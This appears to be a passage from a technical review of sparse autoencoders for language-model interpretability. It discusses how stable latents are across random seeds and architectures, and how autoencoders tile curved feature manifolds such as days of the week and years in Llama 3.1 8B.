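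The overlap fell as the dictionary got wider and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

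Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption shrinks as L0 rises while seed dependence grows. Both do grow with width, and absorption could still contribute, since different runs might absorb different words into different latents.

On GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more latents between seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between ReLU runs on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries. Gemma Scope can't be used for a similar test of JumpReLU because all its autoencoders started from the same seed.

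Keeping the data in the same order probably makes runs agree more, because data order alone can cause a lot of disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the share of latents that had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For two dictionaries that started with identical weights but saw the data in a different order, this share fell during training to 0.300. For dictionaries with different starting weights, it rose to 0.198.

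### Ninety-six runs on one layer

With only two runs, it is hard to tell whether a missing latent is rare or was just missed once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent $i$ in one run, they estimated a reappearance probability from the other 95:

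$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $d_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $r$. A latent counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and as unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in no more than four.

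The average probability of a latent reappearing was about 0.75, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but it leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The same procedure found very few stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stable latents in the main experiment must depend on something GPT-2 learned. Scores for automatically generated explanations were a poor measure of this difference, because many explanations still scored highly on the untrained model.

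### Stability by architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the measurement with other designs on the same layer and at the same width:

| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.810 | 0.003 | 0.833 |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.764 | 0.006 | 0.856 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.619 | 0.053 | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.522 | 0.098 | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.499 | 0.118 | 0.902 |
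| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.523 | 0.097 | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.716 | 0.028 | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.841 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.620 | 0.034 | 0.884 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.602 | 0.038 | 0.902 |

At an L0 of around 60, ReLU had by far the largest share of stable latents but the worst reconstruction. It may be fairer to compare ReLU at an L0 of 91 with TopK at 32, since they explain nearly the same variance. ReLU's lead in the share of stable latents then falls from 0.29 to 0.15. ReLU's higher L0 does not explain the remaining lead, because a higher L0 goes with fewer stable latents in both architectures. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, and JumpReLU's stable share is 0.10 higher.

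Small gaps in this table may not mean much. What appears to be the same TopK setup has a stable share of 0.522 here and 0.447 elsewhere in the paper, with no explanation for the difference. JumpReLU's lead over TopK is only slightly larger than that difference, while ReLU's lead is clearly larger.

TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results, so it made little difference whether latents competed within a token or across a batch. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence. However, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary for many limits at once (see the section on correlated features), also has a hard limit, and its stable share was 0.716, so the training loss must matter as well.

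A mechanism suggested in the same section could explain most of the table. When L0 is too high, TopK's loss doesn't favor the directions $A$ and $B$ over $A - 0.3B$ and $B$, so different seeds could end up with different pairs. An L1 penalty favors the first pair, because the penalty for representing $A$ is 1 with that pair and about 1.34 with the second, if all decoder directions have length one. JumpReLU's sparsity penalty also discourages using a second latent to represent $A$, which may be why its stable share barely changed between L0s of 29 and 93, while TopK's fell by 0.12 between 32 and 80. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that the penalty partly explains JumpReLU's better stability.

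A latent can be stable across runs and still be inaccurate. ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption in SAEBench, and the L1 penalty favors absorption in every run. Two ReLU autoencoders could therefore learn the same latent for words starting with S, with the same failure to fire on "short".

TopK dictionaries can also be stable with little loss of explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with those that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. This suggests that the instability comes from how training proceeds from a random start, since the TopK function itself allows a more stable dictionary. However, some of the pooled latents drifted toward less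 common directions during training, so those directions apparently help reconstruction.

### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

The unstable latents in the main GPT-2 experiment fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar phrases. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

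If an unstable latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may lack that part of activation space, or it may divide the same part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. They calculated the effective rank of each group of latents, an estimate of how many dimensions their directions fill. Out of 768 dimensions, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The leading directions of the unstable latents in one run also reconstructed the unstable latents of another run almost as well as the other run's own leading directions did.

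Some of this overlap is expected because the subspace is large. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of any direction in GPT-2's residual stream. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run worked about equally well on other runs, with an F1 of around 0.7, which is harder to attribute to chance. The unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region in each run, even though their individual directions differ.

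To see whether a shared subspace could cause instability, the researchers created artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of 8 features from a set of 100. Eighty features had unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK autoencoders found the first 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. A few latents are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, so good reconstruction doesn't require the original 20 directions.

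However, rotation within the plane doesn't fully explain such a low probability. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees on either side, so if each run had 20 latents pointing in random directions within the plane, almost all would have a match in any other run. Many of the learned latents probably point partly out of the plane, which would mean they also contain pieces of other features.

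Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the 20 features by adding the reconstruction error back to the unstable latent's direction and clustering the results. They had to know how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the recovered directions didn't improve explained variance. They say the experiment shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but doesn't prove that it produces all the unstable latents in language models. A feature that varies continuously, like those in the next section, might have a similar effect.

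### A consistency of 0.80 for TopK

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic about TopK. They trained seven designs on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents respectively. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions after Hungarian matching:

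| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK's score of 0.82 is the average similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that reappear. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.99 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.82, but only half would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also report how many TopK pairs on Pythia fall into each of five similarity ranges. Together with the average, these counts imply that between 54% and 83% of the pairs pass the threshold. The average reappearance probability of 0.75 on GPT-2 is within that range, so the two studies largely agree about TopK.

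The metric explains only part of the gap to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Their average similarity was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the others, so their overall average must have been below 0.72. (These averages combine encoder and decoder similarity, so the comparison is approximate.)

Training length can't explain the rest of the difference, because longer training normally increases agreement and Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as Paulo and Belrose. Width is a possible cause, since the 42% comes from dictionaries twice as wide, though doubling the width doesn't always lower the stable share. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 32,768 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 0.513 to 0.569, and it fell to 0.316 only at 65,536. The choice of sparsity probably matters more. Song and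 colleagues picked the setting with the highest consistency for each design, which for TopK on Pythia was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. The remaining difference may come from studying the residual stream instead of an MLP's output.

Such comparisons would be easier if papers reported several measures for the same runs, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. It gives the average best similarity, the share of latents above 0.7 and the share that meet the strict definition.

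ReLU was the most stable design on GPT-2 but the least consistent here, which is harder to explain. Dead latents are a likely reason. They never fire, so their directions are arbitrary and lower the average similarity. Song and colleagues found more of them in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries than in TopK and gated ones. The ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 can't have had many, since fewer than 1% of their latents were unstable, and their training included an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma also suggests that the ranking depends on how well training went. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that comparisons of gated and TopK autoencoders differ in how they handle dead latents and in how many they report. Averaging only over latents that fire would test whether dead latents explain ReLU's low consistency.

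### Why TopK might be consistent in theory

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different sets of activations with at most $k$ active latents give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scaling.

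Real autoencoders are far from this ideal. The theorem guarantees that a dataset of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ examples can be varied enough, where $N$ is the number of latents. For $N = 16{,}384$ and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$ examples. Fewer might suffice, but TopK autoencoders also don't reconstruct language-model activations perfectly. Song and colleagues accept that the theorem guarantees nothing for real models and treat their scores on those models as empirical evidence.

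On artificial data that met the theorem's assumptions more closely, TopK directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, and the autoencoders had 16 latents. In another test, TopK autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 features. The best-matching latents still had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature, so two dictionaries could both contain good latents for every feature and still differ.

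The researchers suggest using consistency to choose $k$, because on artificial data TopK recovered the features best when $k$ equaled the true number of active features. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, TopK was most consistent at $k = 80$, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that this layer needs an L0 of 200 to 250. The estimates may differ because, when L0 is too low, training rewards every run for mixing correlated features in the same way, so the runs would agree on the wrong directions.

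### Stable latents have close neighbors

Training many autoencoders to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither.

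The best single predictor of stability was crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. With $k = 64$, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency ranked such pairs correctly only 61% of the time, and a classifier that combined six statistics reached 87%. The researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would allow many alternatives.

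A crowded latent might be more likely to have some direction within the threshold, even if that direction belongs to a different latent. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents fired. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation between matched latents was even higher, at 0.95. The matched latents were therefore responding to the same tokens, but this doesn't show that they have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports output tests for the image model DINOv2, in which more matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

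The crowding result and the finding that unstable latents share a smaller subspace can both be true. Each TopK dictionary on GPT-2 had about 1,600 unstable latents, and a space of 450 to 500 dimensions has room for that many directions without any two being close.

Stability again fell as $k$ rose. About 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. At $k = 256$, 69% of latents were dead, and only about 16% of those that fired were stable. This is an extreme setting, since Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions. The study covers only TopK, so crowding may not predict stability in dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

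### Matching latents between architectures

Hardly any published work seems to match latents directly between architectures on the same activations and compare the result with a seed baseline. The GPT-2 experiments come close, since they cover several designs on one layer at one width, but they compare each run only with others of its own design. They still provide some indirect evidence that ReLU and TopK training tend to produce different dictionaries, because the two designs would otherwise have similar stable shares. Near an L0 of 60, a ReLU dictionary had about 13,300 stable latents and a TopK dictionary about 8,600, so at least 4,700 of the stable ReLU latents can't be matched one-to-one with stable TopK latents.

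This doesn't show which latents differ. To find out, someone would have to look for the latents of a TopK run in several ReLU runs. On GPT-2, about 75% of TopK latents reappear in another TopK run. If only 60% had a match in a ReLU run, the difference of 15 percentage points would be evidence of an architectural effect.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* comes closest to a direct comparison. It matches latents that respond to a single token across dictionaries, such as the latent for "lion" in each. It finds them by comparing each decoder direction with the model's input token embeddings and keeping the latents for which one token clearly stands out. The effect of removing these latents depended on more than the activation function. In Llama Scope, a public collection of TopK dictionaries, removing a token's latent seldom had a lasting effect. In 96–98% of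 cases, the token returned to within twice its previous rank among the model's predictions. Removing the corresponding latents in Gemma Scope and in a set of BatchTopK dictionaries had more effect.

Matching latents by token works even when their directions differ, but it covers few latents. By a stricter test based on when latents fire, only 0.47% of latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B respond to a single token. The study also has no repeated runs of each design, so the random seed could explain some of the differences.

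A more general comparison would need to handle splitting, where one latent corresponds to several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Even when two dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, a latent from each can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have orthogonal decoder directions.

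Suppose a latent in one dictionary corresponds to four in another, each with the same decoder direction as the original but active on a different quarter of its cases. If the four are equally strong, each has a decoder similarity of 1 to the original but an activation similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, decoder similarity gives four matches and activation similarity gives none.

Suvorikova and colleagues propose comparing dictionaries with optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another by moving weight the least total distance. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation, and the method can divide that weight among several latents in the other dictionary. In the example, each of the four latents would receive a quarter of the original latent's weight. If a latent in one dictionary absorbs part of a general feature, it would receive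 the corresponding part of the general latent's weight. Dead latents have no weight, so they wouldn't distort the comparison as they may have for ReLU on Pythia. The researchers have tested the method on four language models, but only between seeds of the same design.

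## Days and years in Llama: how a curved feature is cut up

Some features are curved, unlike the single directions described so far. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the days of the week lie in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. One direction can't represent a loop, so a sparse autoencoder has to divide it among several latents. The sparsity rule affects how many latents the autoencoder uses and where each latent's part of the loop ends.

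Researchers call such a set of activations a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected several from layer 19 of Llama by changing one word or number in a fixed prompt. Temperatures and ages lay roughly along a line, years along a helix, and colors on a curved surface. The model seems to use these shapes, because its answer probabilities for the day names changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next.

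A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, which are easy to confuse. A circle's intrinsic dimension is one because a single angle gives a position on it, but its embedding dimension is two because it fits in a plane but not on a line. A helix also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its embedding dimension is three.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold $\mathcal{M}$. In capture, a small fixed group of latents $S$ reconstructs every point:

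$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad |S| \le k_{\mathcal{M}}$$

Here $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction and $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the embedding dimension. The latents serve as axes, and their activations give the position along the curve. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. In shattering, different latents fire on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, the latents overlap heavily, but no small group of them covers the whole manifold.

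For the days of the week, shattering would give seven latents, one per day. Dilution might give one latent for the weekend, one for Thursday to Saturday and one for Monday alone, with several firing on most days. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives a real example from the temperature manifold, where a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

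To tell the three cases apart, the researchers look at which latents fire together. They fit an Ising model, which gives each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more often than the rest of the dictionary's activity would predict, and negative if less often. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates capture. In a large group, mostly negative couplings indicate shattering, and a mixture of positive and negative couplings indicates dilution.

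### A circle with an ideal encoder

The simplest manifold to work through is a circle of radius one around the origin. Suppose the decoder directions have length one and are evenly spaced with an angle $\alpha$ between neighbors, and there is no decoder bias. Suppose also that an ideal encoder finds the best non-negative activations for every point. A point at an angle $\varphi$ past direction $d_1$, on the way to its neighbor $d_2$, is then exactly

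$$x = \frac{\sin(\alpha - \varphi)}{\sin \alpha}\, d_1 + \frac{\sin \varphi}{\sin \alpha}\, d_2$$

This works for any gap below 180 degrees, so three directions are enough. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ therefore has zero error with three directions and gains nothing from a fourth. Two directions are too few because their non-negative sums stay in the wedge between them. The definition of capture allows only two latents for a circle, which is too strict for autoencoders without negative activations.

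An L1 penalty does favor more directions. The two activations sum to $\cos(\varphi - \alpha/2)/\cos(\alpha/2)$, which averages $2\tan(\alpha/2)/\alpha$ around the circle ($\alpha$ in radians). This average falls towards 1 as the directions get closer together.

If only one latent may fire, its best activation is $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is now the angle to the nearest direction. The squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$, which averages $\tfrac12 - \sin\alpha/(2\alpha)$. With an L0 penalty, either one or two latents can fire. The second removes the error of $\sin^2\varphi$ but adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so it reduces the total loss only where $\sin^2\varphi$ exceeds $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens at points more than about 18 degrees from the nearest direction. These points make up 59% of the circle with four directions, 18% with eight, and none of it with ten or more.

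| Directions | Error, two active | Average L1, two active | Error, one active | Total loss, L0 penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.146 |
| 24 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

Both penalties thus favor finer tiling. TopK with $k = 2$ doesn't, but in a real dictionary the $k$ latents have to cover every feature on the token. If $k$ is small relative to the number of features, using only one latent for the circle leaves one free for another feature, so TopK favors tiling for the same reason that it favors absorption.

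Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder captures a manifold if the dictionary contains a set of axes for it and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below one third in absolute value. Neighbors among eight evenly spaced directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that has already started tiling.

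### What a one-layer encoder can compute

A ReLU encoder can't always produce the ideal activations. With eight directions, the ideal activation of a latent is $\cos\varphi - |\sin\varphi|$, which peaks sharply at the latent's own direction and falls to zero 45 degrees to either side. The encoder can only produce a smooth cap, because its pre-activation is a linear function of the input. If the cap covers the same arc and has the right peak height, the reconstruction is 37% too long halfway between two adjacent directions. Training can lower or widen the cap to reduce this error, but it can't remove it everywhere.

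*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a more general limit. Suppose a sparse code has more entries than the activation has dimensions, and two or more entries can be active at once. Then no encoder with one linear map and an activation function can recover every such code, even when the activation determines the code uniquely. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones is called the amortisation gap. Deeper encoders can reduce it, and on GPT-2 activations they also gave more interpretable latents.

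Four directions on a circle are an exception. The gap between neighbors is then 90 degrees, so the ideal activation is $\cos\varphi$ wherever that is positive, and a ReLU encoder with zero biases computes it exactly. The latents form two opposite pairs, one along each axis.

These two cases help explain the results Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) report in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

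When the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead leveled off at about two latents per embedding dimension, or four for a circle. JumpReLU autoencoders, trained with a different penalty, behaved much the same way in both tests. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since features in language models differ in intensity.

A likely reason is that each latent fires on a half-space. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.71 fires within 45 degrees of its direction. At radius 0.5 it never fires, and at radius 2 it fires within 69 degrees. No single threshold gives it the same arc at every radius. Under an L1 penalty, an ideal encoder would still benefit from finer tiling, because doubling a point's distance from the origin only doubles its activations. A one-layer ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can't produce those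 activations.

Since TopK without biases selects the same latents at every distance from the origin, it could keep tiling where ReLU and JumpReLU stop. Michaud and colleagues didn't train TopK autoencoders, but this prediction would be easy to test on the same data.

### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues tested TopK on more complicated artificial data. They used 48 shapes, six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices, Swiss rolls and line segments. Each shape had its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The autoencoders had 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

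To score how well the autoencoder captured a shape, the researchers took the shape's true contributions to the data and picked the decoder directions that best explained them. The number of directions they picked was close to the shape's embedding dimension. They then set all other latents to zero and measured how much of the shape's variance the remaining ones reconstructed.

The score was highest near $k = 4$. With a lower $k$, several shapes shared the same latents. This looks more like the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low than like shattering, since it doesn't quite match the definition of shattering. With a higher $k$, several redundant latents fired on each point, which is dilution.

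The best score, at $k = 4$, is harder to explain. Each data point contains four shapes, so $k = 4$ leaves an average of one active latent per shape. But four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so a fixed set of axes would need about ten active latents. The Ising couplings separated the 48 shapes most clearly when $k$ was between 8 and 16, which fits that number better. The score may therefore measure something looser than capture as defined. The evidence that the score declines below $k = 4$ is also weak, since 3 was the only lower value tested.

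Two other choices affect the score. The researchers centered every shape on the origin, so two non-negative latents can't fully reconstruct a circle. Even a dictionary with four shared axis latents per circle would lose points when the test allowed only two. The 48 subspaces also total only about 126 dimensions, so they just fit into 128. By the paper's definition, superposition requires more total dimensions than the space has, and real activations are probably much more crowded.

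### Five architectures on one layer of Llama

For the language-model experiments, Bhalla and colleagues trained ReLU (with an L1 penalty), JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The L0 was 64, 128 or 256, except for the ReLU autoencoders, for which they report only the penalty strength.

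The main result is a curve of explained variance against the number of latents allowed, with the most useful latents added first. The curve levels off only when the number of latents is well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions, so the dictionaries did not capture the manifolds in small groups of latents. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders dilute the manifolds. If each axis needs two latents, that would explain part of the excess, but probably not all of it.

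The curve averages over all manifolds and architectures, and the paper doesn't show separate curves, even in its appendices. The circle calculation suggests that L1 dictionaries should spread a manifold over more latents than TopK dictionaries with a generous budget, but the published results can't confirm or rule this out.

The appendices list each dictionary's explained variance, which is similar across architectures, mostly between 84% and 89%. According to the paper, the analysis covered only dictionaries above 85%, but nine of the 25 listed are below that. One L1 dictionary is listed at 96%, which may be an error, because it has the strongest penalty and a stronger penalty normally worsens reconstruction.

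#### Days of the week

Plots of the days of the week show the architectural differences most clearly. The researchers sampled points from the three-dimensional space that contains most of the loop's variation, ran them through each autoencoder and colored each point by its most active latent. In every architecture, different latents were most active near different days. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while L1 latents separated the days with flat boundaries. Both patterns resemble the firing regions that Hindupur and colleagues derived.

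However, these plots show only the most active latent at each point, not the full region where each latent fires, so they can't distinguish shattering from dilution. The paper gives no count of latents per day for any architecture. Under both ReLU and TopK, the most active latent is the one with the highest pre-activation, so switching from one to the other would not change the plot if the weights and biases stayed the same. (JumpReLU could change it, because the latent with the highest pre-activation might not reach its own threshold.) The different patterns must therefore come from the weights and biases that each kind of training produced.

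#### Years

For the years, the researchers used 199 prompts and plotted the ten most relevant latents of each dictionary against the date. Most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. The paper doesn't analyze the exceptions by architecture.

A last-digit latent is an unusual tile because it covers about 20 separate points along the helix. Ten last-digit latents and 20 decade latents can together identify any of the 199 years, with two latents active at a time. Using a separate latent for each year would require only one active latent, but 199 latents in the dictionary. Each plot shows only ten latents, so a dictionary could also contain many single-year latents that don't appear.

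The last-digit latents may also have a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The researchers measured the activation at the last token of the prompt, which would be the final digit. A latent that fires on every year ending in 7 might therefore be responding to the token "7", whether or not the number is a year. Measuring these latents on other numbers, such as prices or page numbers, would settle the question.

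#### Agreement between architectures

An appendix compares the dictionaries using optimal transport, the method that Suvorikova and colleagues proposed for comparing seeds. Across architectures, decoder directions agreed only weakly, activations on random text agreed slightly better, and activations on a single manifold agreed strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries share the geometry of a manifold but not the individual latents that represent it.

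Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any dictionary that reconstructs the days well must have different activations for Monday and Friday. The weak agreement between directions is also hard to attribute to architecture without a comparison between seeds. Tiling could explain part of the seed dependence in the last section, since two runs could divide the same loop at different points and both reconstruct it well.

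Cosine similarity between decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold. The researchers took three latents each for colors, days and temperatures, and tried to recover the three groups. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together both separated the groups clearly, but decoder similarity did not. Matching latents by direction could therefore fail to show that two dictionaries represent the same manifold with different tiles.

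The study also included SpaDE, the distance-based encoder from the section on firing regions, but it explained only about 62% of the variance. Bhalla and colleagues prove that prototypes like SpaDE's can't represent one manifold separately when activations are sums of points from several manifolds.

### When tiling crowds out rarer features

A latent that tiles a common manifold isn't available for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocating $N$ latents. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

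$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature alone. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption and superposition.

For a feature with a single direction, the first latent removes most of the loss and further latents don't help. The best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. The loss on a manifold may fall gradually instead, so a second or hundredth latent can still be worth adding. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the angle above). If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width of the dictionary. If it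 is smaller, the number grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, all others had a single direction, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. A $\beta$ of 0.05 would give about this number. When the manifold has $n$ = 97 million latents, adding one more improves the loss by $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, about as much as representing the three-millionth feature.

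#### Does this happen in practice?

The researchers don't claim to know whether real dictionaries are in this situation. They measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions with a fixed radius. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how quickly firing frequencies decline across the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The slopes were -0.57 and -0.74, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the model's slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and tiling harmless. A more speculative estimate, based on how language model performance improves with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, which would make tiling a problem if $\beta$ were 0.05.

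The early plateau is a stronger reason to doubt that tiling displaces many features, at least in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries. If extra latents stop helping after two per dimension, a six-dimensional manifold takes up about 12 latents, not millions. If TopK dictionaries can keep tiling at varying distances from the origin, they might use more latents on common manifolds and have fewer left for other features.

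Very fine tiling should also be detectable, because neighboring tiles have similar decoder directions. With 24 evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbors have a cosine of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs this similar in the JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine with their nearest neighbor was above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined, all of those neighbors were dead, and many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold with these latents and then dropped one of each pair to reduce L0.

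An L1 dictionary for the image model InceptionV1 had many more near-identical pairs. These could reflect finer tiling, but they could also be duplicates, because splitting an activation between two identical latents doubles the L0 penalty but leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. The two dictionaries were also trained on different models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the activation function. Neither test would detect coarser tiling, since eight directions evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of only 0.71 between neighbors.

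### Selecting blocks of latents

If manifolds are the real units, an autoencoder could select a whole subspace at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the latents into blocks of, for example, three. The encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest activation vectors and leaves all activations within those blocks unchanged. The activations can be negative, so one block of two latents can represent an entire circle. Once the block is active, dividing the circle into smaller arcs doesn't make the code sparser.

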